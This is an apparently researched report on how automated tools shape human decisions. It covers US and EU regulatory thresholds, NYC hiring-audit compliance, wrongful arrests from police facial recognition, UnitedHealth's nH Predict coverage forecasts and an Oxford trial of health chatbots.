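The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but several narrower rules define how much influence a tool must have on a decision before duties apply. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued one for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An agency's AI is "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. "Principal" implies that other evidence can play a part, but the memo gives no method for weighing an output against it.

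California's privacy agency chose a higher threshold for businesses. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, with the main duties starting a year later. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the agency dropped this in 2025.

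New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. A tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

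The next table applies these wordings to software that ranks job applicants. The federal column assumes that the employer is a federal agency.

| How the employer uses the ranking | M-25-21 | California | New York City | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below rank 50 unread | Covered | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Reads and analyses every application, but gives the ranking the most weight | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered | High-risk |
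| Reads and analyses every application, and gives experience more weight than the ranking | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered | High-risk |

California's definition of human involvement comes closest to an independent check because the reviewer has to consider more than the output, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. New York's test is simple to calculate, but employers can easily avoid it. An employer that gave experience a weight of 34% and each of two vendors' scores 33% would fall outside it, even though software would supply two-thirds of the total. The Commission's rule on linked systems is designed to prevent this.

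### What happened in New York

An employer in New York City decides for itself whether its tool meets the city's definition. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit report might not use such tools, might have concluded that their tools don't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to announce it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

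The published audits also looked surprisingly good. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law, and nearly all the audits reported ratios above that threshold. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and published no audit.

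In its audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the Office of the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

These findings show how hard it is to enforce a threshold that depends on facts only the employer knows. A company can reduce the official weight of a score without changing how recruiters use it, and candidates who never learn that software scored them are unlikely to complain. The findings don't show how many employers broke the law, because the auditors' cases were only potential violations and some of the 373 employers in the earlier study probably had no scoring tool.

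The EU's registration duty should help, because a provider that claims an exemption leaves a record that officials can check. But a provider that concludes its system has no listed use, as the maker of the call-transcription software could, doesn't have to register it. And because the database records how providers intend their systems to be used, officials would still have to visit an employer to find out how much weight its recruiters give the output.

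### Software that reorders scans

The legal position is unsettled for software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. If the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) and cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. The Commission points out that this exemption applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Otherwise, the maker could argue that the software performs only a preparatory task, since the radiologist still reads every scan.

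The dispute is therefore about whether the software is a medical device, which depends on whether it has a medical purpose. Khan and Saeed describe two ways to decide. On a formalist reading, the manufacturer's declared purpose settles the question, so a manufacturer might avoid the device rules by calling its product a workflow tool. On a functional reading, the software's actual capacity to influence decisions about patients matters too. Khan and Saeed prefer the functional reading, as long as the software uses an individual patient's data and its influence on care is reasonably foreseeable. They think software that reorders scans by suspected disease may then count as a device, while a dashboard showing how many scans a department has processed would not.

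Their conclusion seems right for this software, and may hold even without the functional reading. To move a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the list, the software has to examine that patient's images for signs of disease, which is hard to describe as administrative work. Sorting scans by the urgency the referring doctor had marked would be easier to describe that way. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. Those classes require outside assessment, so the software would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

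If the formalist reading prevailed, whether the software counted as high-risk could depend on where a hospital used it. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, and under the Commission's draft, AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment. The same program might not be high-risk under either route if a hospital used it only for routine outpatient scans.

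High-risk status would still leave open how accurate the software has to be. A program that orders the reading list and one that clears patients to go home could have the same legal duties, so any difference in required accuracy would have to come from what is "appropriate" for each purpose. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for products where sector law protects people equally well, so the bodies that assess medical devices may end up largely deciding what accuracy is appropriate.

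Suppose a hospital bought the list-ordering program and began using it to send patients home. If the program was already high-risk, Article 25's rule on changed purposes wouldn't make the hospital a provider. Once the rules for devices apply in August 2028, the hospital would be breaching its duty to follow the instructions, but the breach would come to light only if someone noticed that radiologists had stopped reading the scans at the bottom of the list.

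## Police facial recognition: from investigative lead to arrest

Police in the United States use facial recognition to identify people in photographs. Official guidance is unusually clear that detectives may investigate a person the software identifies, but that the result alone doesn't justify an arrest. Even so, police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after an incorrect result, usually after someone had looked at the photographs and accepted the match.

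### How a search works

A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code called a template and compares it with the templates of known people in a *gallery*. It gives each comparison a *similarity score* and returns a ranked list of the highest-scoring faces, which can include dozens or hundreds of people. The person in the probe image may be far down the list, or may not be in the gallery at all, in which case everyone on the list is the wrong person.

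This description comes from *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the lawyers Lipton, Rao and colleagues filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman suing over a wrongful arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, a system that many Florida police forces can search. In 2022 its gallery held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photos.

In a gallery that large, even very rare errors add up. Suppose police consider only candidates above a certain score, and that photos of two different people reach that score once in ten million comparisons. Real rates depend on the software and get worse when the probe image is poor. Suppose also that the wanted person is in the gallery half the time, and that when he is, the software finds him nine times in ten.

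| Images in the gallery | Wrong candidates per search | Right candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 38.5 million | 3.85 | 0.45 | 10% |

A candidate with a similarity score of 93% could appear in any of these rows. The score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that they show the same person, and some systems report it on a scale from 0 to 1,000. To work out that probability, police would also need to know the size of the gallery, how likely the suspect is to be in it, and how often strangers score that high. Even if the match is correct, the person in the picture may not have committed the crime.

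Error rates also differ between groups of people. In a letter to a Maryland police chief, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false positives were up to 100 times more common for images of Asian and Black people. With a gap that large, if one stranger in ten million reaches a given score in one group, one in 100,000 could reach it in another. Software has changed since those tests, so the gap may be different now.

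A facial recognition match with a one-in-ten chance of being correct can still be a useful lead. A detective who spends an hour on each of ten such matches will find, on average, one person who is in the picture, and can often rule out the others from records without contacting them. If police arrested all ten people instead, they would jail nine innocent people on average.

### The rule on using a result

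The ACLU's letter quotes a 2017 Justice Department template for police policies, which describes search results as "an investigative lead only". The template adds that results don't establish *probable cause*. American police need probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe someone committed a crime, to make an arrest. Under the template, agencies should also pass this warning on to anyone who receives a result, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. A 2019 guide by a task force that included the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more".

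In effect, the guidance permits triage and requires an independent check before an arrest. But local policies may not define what counts as a check. For example, the police department in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, calls results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but its policy doesn't include instructions for making that determination.

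### Robert Dillon's arrest

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then searched for the man using these photos, in which his face is blurred, turned from the camera and partly in shadow. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported Dillon as "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe the sergeant didn't warn that this was only a lead or mention how many other candidates there were.

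The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon told him that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. They never showed the girl any photographs. According to the complaint, the case was then inactive for six months before the officer applied for an arrest warrant at the end of July 2024. A judge signed it the next day. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

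The warrant application told the judge about the "93% match" and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out that:

- licence plate readers hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after;
- the manager had described the man as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away;
- Dillon had denied being there and described his scar;
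- the photos used for the search were poor, and the department's own policy treated results only as leads;
- the manager had been busy and hadn't witnessed the man's approach to the girl.

The judge heard about the photograph but not about the plate-reader result or the manager's remark about a regular customer. The plate-reader result is fairly weak evidence, because readers don't cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. The manager's remark is much stronger, because someone who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. If she was right about the regular customer, she was almost certainly wrong about the photograph.

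The police also had ways to check that didn't depend on anyone's appearance. The man seems to have ordered through a phone app, which would have left payment or account records. Older footage might have shown a regular customer's earlier visits more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for the records or the older footage.

These are allegations in an ongoing lawsuit. Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment beyond saying that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. The Sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant reported the "93% match", said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office replied that results are "never 'matches'"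 and blamed "a people problem".

The Pinellas office's role is less clear. The ACLU's June press release, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), says the search used the Pinellas system and names that office among the agencies Dillon was suing. The amended complaint, filed in July, doesn't say which system the sergeant searched, and the Pinellas office is no longer a defendant.

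The complaint describes a second case at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In March 2026, well over a year after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon, police arrested Jalil Richardson for a car theft in Jacksonville. At the time of the theft, he had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away. Staff had called the search result an "85% match" and shown the victim a photo line-up. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

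### Reno and Maryland

A police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger for trespassing despite good evidence that the facial recognition match against him was wrong. In September 2023 the Peppermill casino's system had flagged Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger had shown valid identification, according to This Is Reno Radio (2026). In body-camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, the officer concedes that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger" but mentions a "100%" match. Killinger was in custody for about four hours.

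The officer later acknowledged under oath that he hadn't been trained in facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he also said that he had made up to hundreds of such arrests and that this was department policy. If so, his department accepted a private company's alert as sufficient grounds for arrest, and he wasn't gradually giving a lead more weight than the rules allowed.

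IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest for Crime* reports that the casino has settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project took up his case in September 2026. In October, the main issue in the police department's liability was training, according to the headline of *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

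A casino's list of banned people is much shorter than Florida's gallery, but the casino searches it far more often. If it checks 10,000 visitors a day against 1,000 banned faces, it makes ten million comparisons. At the error rate assumed earlier, it would stop about one innocent visitor a day. That may be acceptable if the visitor only has to show a driving licence, but not if a police officer treats the alert as proof.

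In Kimberlee Williams's case, the warning about facial recognition was dropped as investigators passed her name along. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. As Yu and Wessler of the ACLU explain, a bank investigator sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name.

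According to the ACLU's letter, the investigator then wrote in a memo to police in the first county that an alert "using facial recognition software" had suggested Williams as the suspect. Ten days later, he wrote in a memo to the other two counties only that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in the earlier case. A detective in the first county wrote in an email that he didn't know how the bank had identified her and that police would need a separate verification. A detective in Anne Arundel County, who had received a copy of this email, put the bank's wording into her own report, compared Williams's old arrest photos with the footage, and sought a warrant.

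Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Security staff at a military base found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021, while she was helping her daughter deliver food. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

Even a detective who receives the warning may not pass it on. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarises a brief that defence lawyers and civil liberties groups filed supporting a defendant. The brief says a detective knew that a search result was only a lead, but removed every mention of facial recognition from his application for a search warrant. A judge who doesn't know about the search can't ask how large the gallery was or whether anyone checked the result.

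### Why a line-up isn't an independent check

For a photo line-up, police usually put a suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. But a suspect found by facial recognition was selected because he resembles the person in the footage, so he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who picks the most familiar face is therefore likely to pick the software's candidate even if he is innocent.

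Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If an innocent candidate looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, she might pick him 10% of the time, and her choice would raise the chance that police had the right person from 10% to about 47%. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, her choice would raise that chance only to about 13%. She may be equally confident in both cases. These rates are made up, but a line-up always provides weaker evidence when witnesses are more likely to pick innocent candidates.

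A federal court in Michigan accepted this reasoning in August 2025, in a case over the Detroit police's arrest of Porcha Woodruff. In a passage quoted in the ACLU's letter, the court found that a witness is likely to select a false match from a photo line-up, because the software looks for the faces closest to the suspect's.

An officer who compares the photographs herself has the same problem, and she also knows whom the software suggested. In Anne Arundel County, the detective's comparison confirmed that Williams looked like the impostor, but the software had suggested her because of that resemblance. Training may not solve this. Dillon's complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% among professional face examiners in simulated facial recognition tasks.

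An independent check has to use evidence that doesn't depend on appearance. Phone location data, payment records or a work rota could show where a candidate was at the time of the crime. Such evidence would probably have cleared Dillon, Williams and Richardson, who were all hundreds of miles away.

### What the known cases leave out

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 wrongful arrests, and by June the ACLU's count had reached 15. According to Dillon's complaint, in more than half of the 15, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up that included someone the software had suggested.

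The true number is probably higher. Police arrested Williams in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. A defendant may never find out that facial recognition led police to him, especially if the warrant application doesn't mention it. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may also never appear on a list like this.

The count of wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate, because there is no national figure for how many searches police run, how many produce a correct lead, or how many end in an arrest. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida system alone in 2022. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a much worse record out of a thousand arrests than out of a million. The Reno officer's testimony about hundreds of arrests shows how much activity the count could miss, though many of those people may really have been trespassing.

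Yu and Wessler report that most of the known cases involve Black people. This is consistent with the higher error rates in the 2019 tests, but it could also reflect whose photographs are in the galleries and which suspects police search for. The list can't show how much each factor contributes, or whether police who use facial recognition arrest more innocent people than police who rely on tips and witnesses, which can also be wrong.

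### Whose mistake it is

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office can reasonably argue that the users were at fault. Its system finds similar faces, and its training materials describe it as "an investigative tool only". Biometric Update reports that the office also had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system. On this view, an officer who ignores a denial, a scar and a 300-mile journey would also have arrested the wrong man on an anonymous tip.

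That explains much of what went wrong in Dillon's case, but a search differs from a tip. Someone who phones the police with a name usually knows the person, who probably lives nearby. A search of 38.5 million images can find a stranger at the other end of the state who looks more like the suspect than anyone the caller knows. Its errors therefore tend to convince witnesses and detectives. Even careful officers can be misled if they believe that a line-up is a separate check.

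The people who run searches also influence how others use the results. The sergeant in Jacksonville reported a "93% match" to the investigating officer, which looked like a probability, without the information needed to interpret it. According to Dillon's complaint, the sheriff's office had no written policy requiring staff to check image quality, disclose the other candidates or attach a warning. As with stroke alerts, testing only the software's accuracy would miss this problem.

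### Detroit's settlement and other remedies

Detroit police agreed to a stricter rule in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020. According to Yu and Wessler, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. Such a rule is more useful than telling officers to investigate further, because it stops them from relying on a photo line-up, the check that keeps failing, as the only confirmation of a lead.

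The rule would probably have stopped Dillon's warrant, which relied on a search and a line-up. It fits the other cases less well. The Reno officer made an arrest on the spot, without a warrant. The Anne Arundel detective used her own comparison instead of a line-up, and the bank's memo to her didn't mention facial recognition. A rule about facial recognition leads works only if the officer knows she has one, so police would also need to record where a name came from and disclose it to the judge.

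There is little evidence on whether Detroit's rule works. Three of the known wrongful arrests took place there between 2019 and early 2023, and none are known to have happened there since the settlement. That is encouraging, but Detroit also had no known case in the months just before the settlement, and a wrongful arrest can take years to become public.

Warnings have worked less well. Jacksonville Beach had a written policy, and the Ohio detective had been told his result was only a lead. Sparks, a city next to Reno, still plans to rely partly on a disclaimer, but it will also restrict access to five police employees. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition, which prevents these errors but also gives up any correct leads. To compare these options, a city would need to know how many searches its police run, how many arrests follow, and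 how many of those cases prosecutors later drop because police had the wrong person.

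## nH Predict: forecasts of recovery time and decisions to end coverage

In most of the police cases, officers gave a search result more weight than official guidance allowed. An employer can also push its staff to rely on an output, and reporters found evidence that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, did so. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the forecast is only a guide. Families suing the company say the forecast determined when their relatives' coverage ended.

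The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans. These are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, and the insurer must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare, including short stays in a skilled nursing facility for nursing and therapy after an illness or injury. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of such a stay to traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. An insurer can therefore save a lot by ending stays early.

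### The tool and its stated purpose

The program uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then assesses the patient's mobility and cognitive capacity and predicts their medical needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024).

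A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson, quoted by Brown (2023), said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and helps tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need. The company says only medical directors, who are doctors, decide on coverage. Humana, another insurer facing a lawsuit over nH Predict, gives a similar account in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025).

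A forecast can be useful for planning. If a family expects a patient home in about 17 days, they can order a hospital bed and arrange for someone to stay with her. If she needs another week, they can change the arrangements. The same error is much more serious if the insurer stops paying on day 17.

### Documents, testimony and allegations

Documents obtained by STAT, a health news site, are the main evidence that the forecast became more than a guide. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they show that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the forecast number of days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. STAT's summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that staff who didn't keep close to the forecasts could lose their jobs, and that whistleblowers complained that the technology was taking over their medical judgement.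 These complaints are testimony, so they are weaker evidence than the written targets, but they help explain how the targets affected people's work.

In one patient's records, STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the program's forecast of 16.6 days while arguing that the patient had recovered enough to stop qualifying for coverage. The insurer denied payment two days later. The Senate report includes a naviHealth document with the same forecast, probably for the same patient, whose lawyer said the denial came on her 17th day in the facility. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and she entered the facility in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The case shows that a doctor can make the decision, as UnitedHealth says its doctors do, and still use the forecast as a reason.

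The Senate investigators reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare's data showed that it refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing these requests. The figures are good evidence that refusals rose, but they cover admissions, not decisions to end a stay, and they don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. According to notes on a January 2022 presentation, a care coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the program decided admissions.

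The report's clearest evidence of software increasing refusals concerns a different tool, an "auto authorization" model. According to minutes of a 2021 company meeting, tests of this model led to faster reviews and more refusals. The explanation recorded in the minutes for the additional refusals was that reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

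The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a "90% error rate". This is an allegation by the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth, who base it on the share of appeals that patients win.

### How a good forecast becomes a bad limit

Suppose the program's data on five patients are alike, so it forecasts 17 days for each of them. They turn out to need different amounts of care.

| Patient | Days needed | Days covered if the limit is 17 | Days lost |
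|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| E | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| Mean | 17 | 14 | 3 |

The forecast equals the mean, so an insurer could use it to budget for all five. If the insurer used it as a limit on each person's coverage, D would lose two days of care and E would lose 13, and E couldn't use the days that A doesn't need.

By day 17, A, B and C have gone home. Only D and E are still in the facility, and the forecast was too short for both. So if a patient is still receiving necessary therapy when the forecast runs out, that is a good reason to think the forecast was wrong for her.

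A staff target can turn the forecast into a limit without anyone announcing a new rule. A case manager who looks after all five patients can meet a 1% target for the group while giving everyone the care they need, because the forecasts and the actual needs both total 85 days. But if she looks after only D and E, they need 49 days against a forecast of 34, which is 44% over, and she can meet the target only by ending someone's care early. If the target applies to each patient separately, she has a margin of about four hours on a 17-day stay. STAT's summary calls the 1% figure an "overall target", which suggests that it applies to the group, but a group target would still put pressure on anyone with several slow-healing patients.

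Ordinary monitoring could make this drift look like an improvement. In the example, the forecast is off from the number of days needed by six days on average. Once the insurer ends coverage for D and E at day 17, the forecast is off from the actual length of stay by an average of only three days. If the developers then added these shortened stays to the database, the forecast for the next similar patient would fall to 14 days.

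UnitedHealth could reasonably answer that some patients stay longer than they need to. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less of this care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better on outcomes such as returning to hospital. Shorter stays may do no harm on average. That would be a reason to look closely at long stays, but not to end E's care just because most people like her recover sooner.

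### What Medicare requires

Medicare covers a stay based on what the patient needs now. According to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra Health, a contractor that reviews Medicare appeals, the patient must need daily skilled nursing or therapy that is medically necessary and that only an inpatient facility can safely provide. The patient doesn't have to be capable of a full recovery, because care that prevents further decline also counts. Coverage is limited to 100 days, but no rule ends it when a typical patient would have recovered.

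The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for private Medicare plans starting in 2024. The plans can apply their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's aren't fully established. Once a plan approves a course of treatment, the approval must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary, given the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation.

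In a February 2024 memo to insurers, CMS said that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. Before sending a termination notice, the plan has to reassess the patient and establish that she no longer meets the criteria for her current level of care.

The requirement is clear but may be hard to enforce. A medical director who knows the forecast and the staff target can reassess the patient, conclude that she has recovered enough and record a clinical reason. Like the detective who compared photographs after software suggested a name, the director may not be an independent check. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing human reviewers. Banning staff targets tied to forecasts would address the cause more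 directly.

### What successful appeals can show

A patient normally gets at least two days' notice that her coverage is ending. She can appeal to an outside reviewer by noon on the day before the termination date, according to *Your right to a fast appeal*, Medicare's guide for patients. If she wins, the plan can send another notice, but since January 2025 it has had to explain what has changed in her condition.

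Public figures on appeals cover two different types of decision, those on requests for admission to nursing facilities and those to end a stay. The federal health department's inspector general examined admission requests at 19 insurers in June 2024 (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). Acentra's figures concern notices ending a stay. *News to Note* (American College of Physician Advisors, 2026) reports how often Acentra sided with patients, and *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) gives Acentra's results for repeat appeals.

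| Decision under appeal | Who reversed it | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing admission, all 19 insurers | The insurer | 95% |
| Refusing admission, cases naviHealth handled | The insurer | 97% |
| Ending coverage of a stay | Outside reviewer | 48% |
| Ending coverage again during the same stay | Outside reviewer | 77% |

None of these figures is an error rate for nH Predict. The first two rows concern a different decision from the one in the lawsuit, and the last two combine data from many insurers, whether or not they used a forecast.

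HHS OIG found that patients and their providers appealed only 18% of the refused admissions. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means 180 appeals and about 171 reversals. From the appeals alone, we can tell only that insurers were wrong in somewhere between about 17% of refusals, if the other 820 were all correct, and about 99%, if they were all incorrect.

The lawsuit's figures are even less conclusive. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the complaint as alleging that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would be about two appeals per 1,000 denials. Even if patients won nearly all of those appeals, the win rate would tell us almost nothing about the other 998 denials.

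People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the success rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with the greatest needs may be too ill to appeal. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman with a broken leg and multiple sclerosis who received her first termination notice after seven days. She appealed six times in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and left the facility after the last denial.

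Insurers may also reverse a refusal that they still think was right. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, points out that if an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's quality rating. Acentra has no such incentive, so its 48% is better evidence of error than the higher figures for admissions. That figure suggests the plan was wrong in about half the cases where patients challenged the end of their coverage.

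The admission figures still cast doubt on the first review, because insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth issued. Either the original reviewers often lacked or missed important evidence, or the insurers are abandoning decisions they could defend. Neither explanation supports the idea that a human reviewer reliably catches mistakes before they affect the patient.

### Where the lawsuit stands

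*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, states as fact that the algorithm ended the coverage, but no court has found that it did.

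In February 2025 the court let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* quotes the judge's explanation that the court could resolve these two claims by reviewing insurance documents, without regulating the same matters as Medicare's rules. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid for a promised claims-review process and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it. The dispute is therefore about how much the forecast influenced decisions, and the plaintiffs could win even if the forecasts were accurate on average.

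The parties are still gathering evidence. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. If the documents show each patient's forecast and the date coverage ended, experts could check whether covered stays ended both before and after the forecast dates, as patients' needs would suggest, or clustered at those dates.

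The plaintiffs also want to represent other members in a class action. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may slip, because in September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) that month also asked both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

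## Health chatbots: from exam answers to what patients do

A health chatbot's advice goes straight to the patient, often with nobody else to check it, whereas NaviHealth's forecasts reached patients through an insurer's staff. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

The same advice can answer a written test case, tell someone how urgently to seek care, or guide what that person does. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model that names the right illness may still tell a patient to wait too long, and a patient may misunderstand or ignore good advice.

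### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the medical knowledge in language models with what people get from using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right next step for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

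The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to respond as if they were at home with these symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any method they would normally use. Most people in the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

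| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the next step, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

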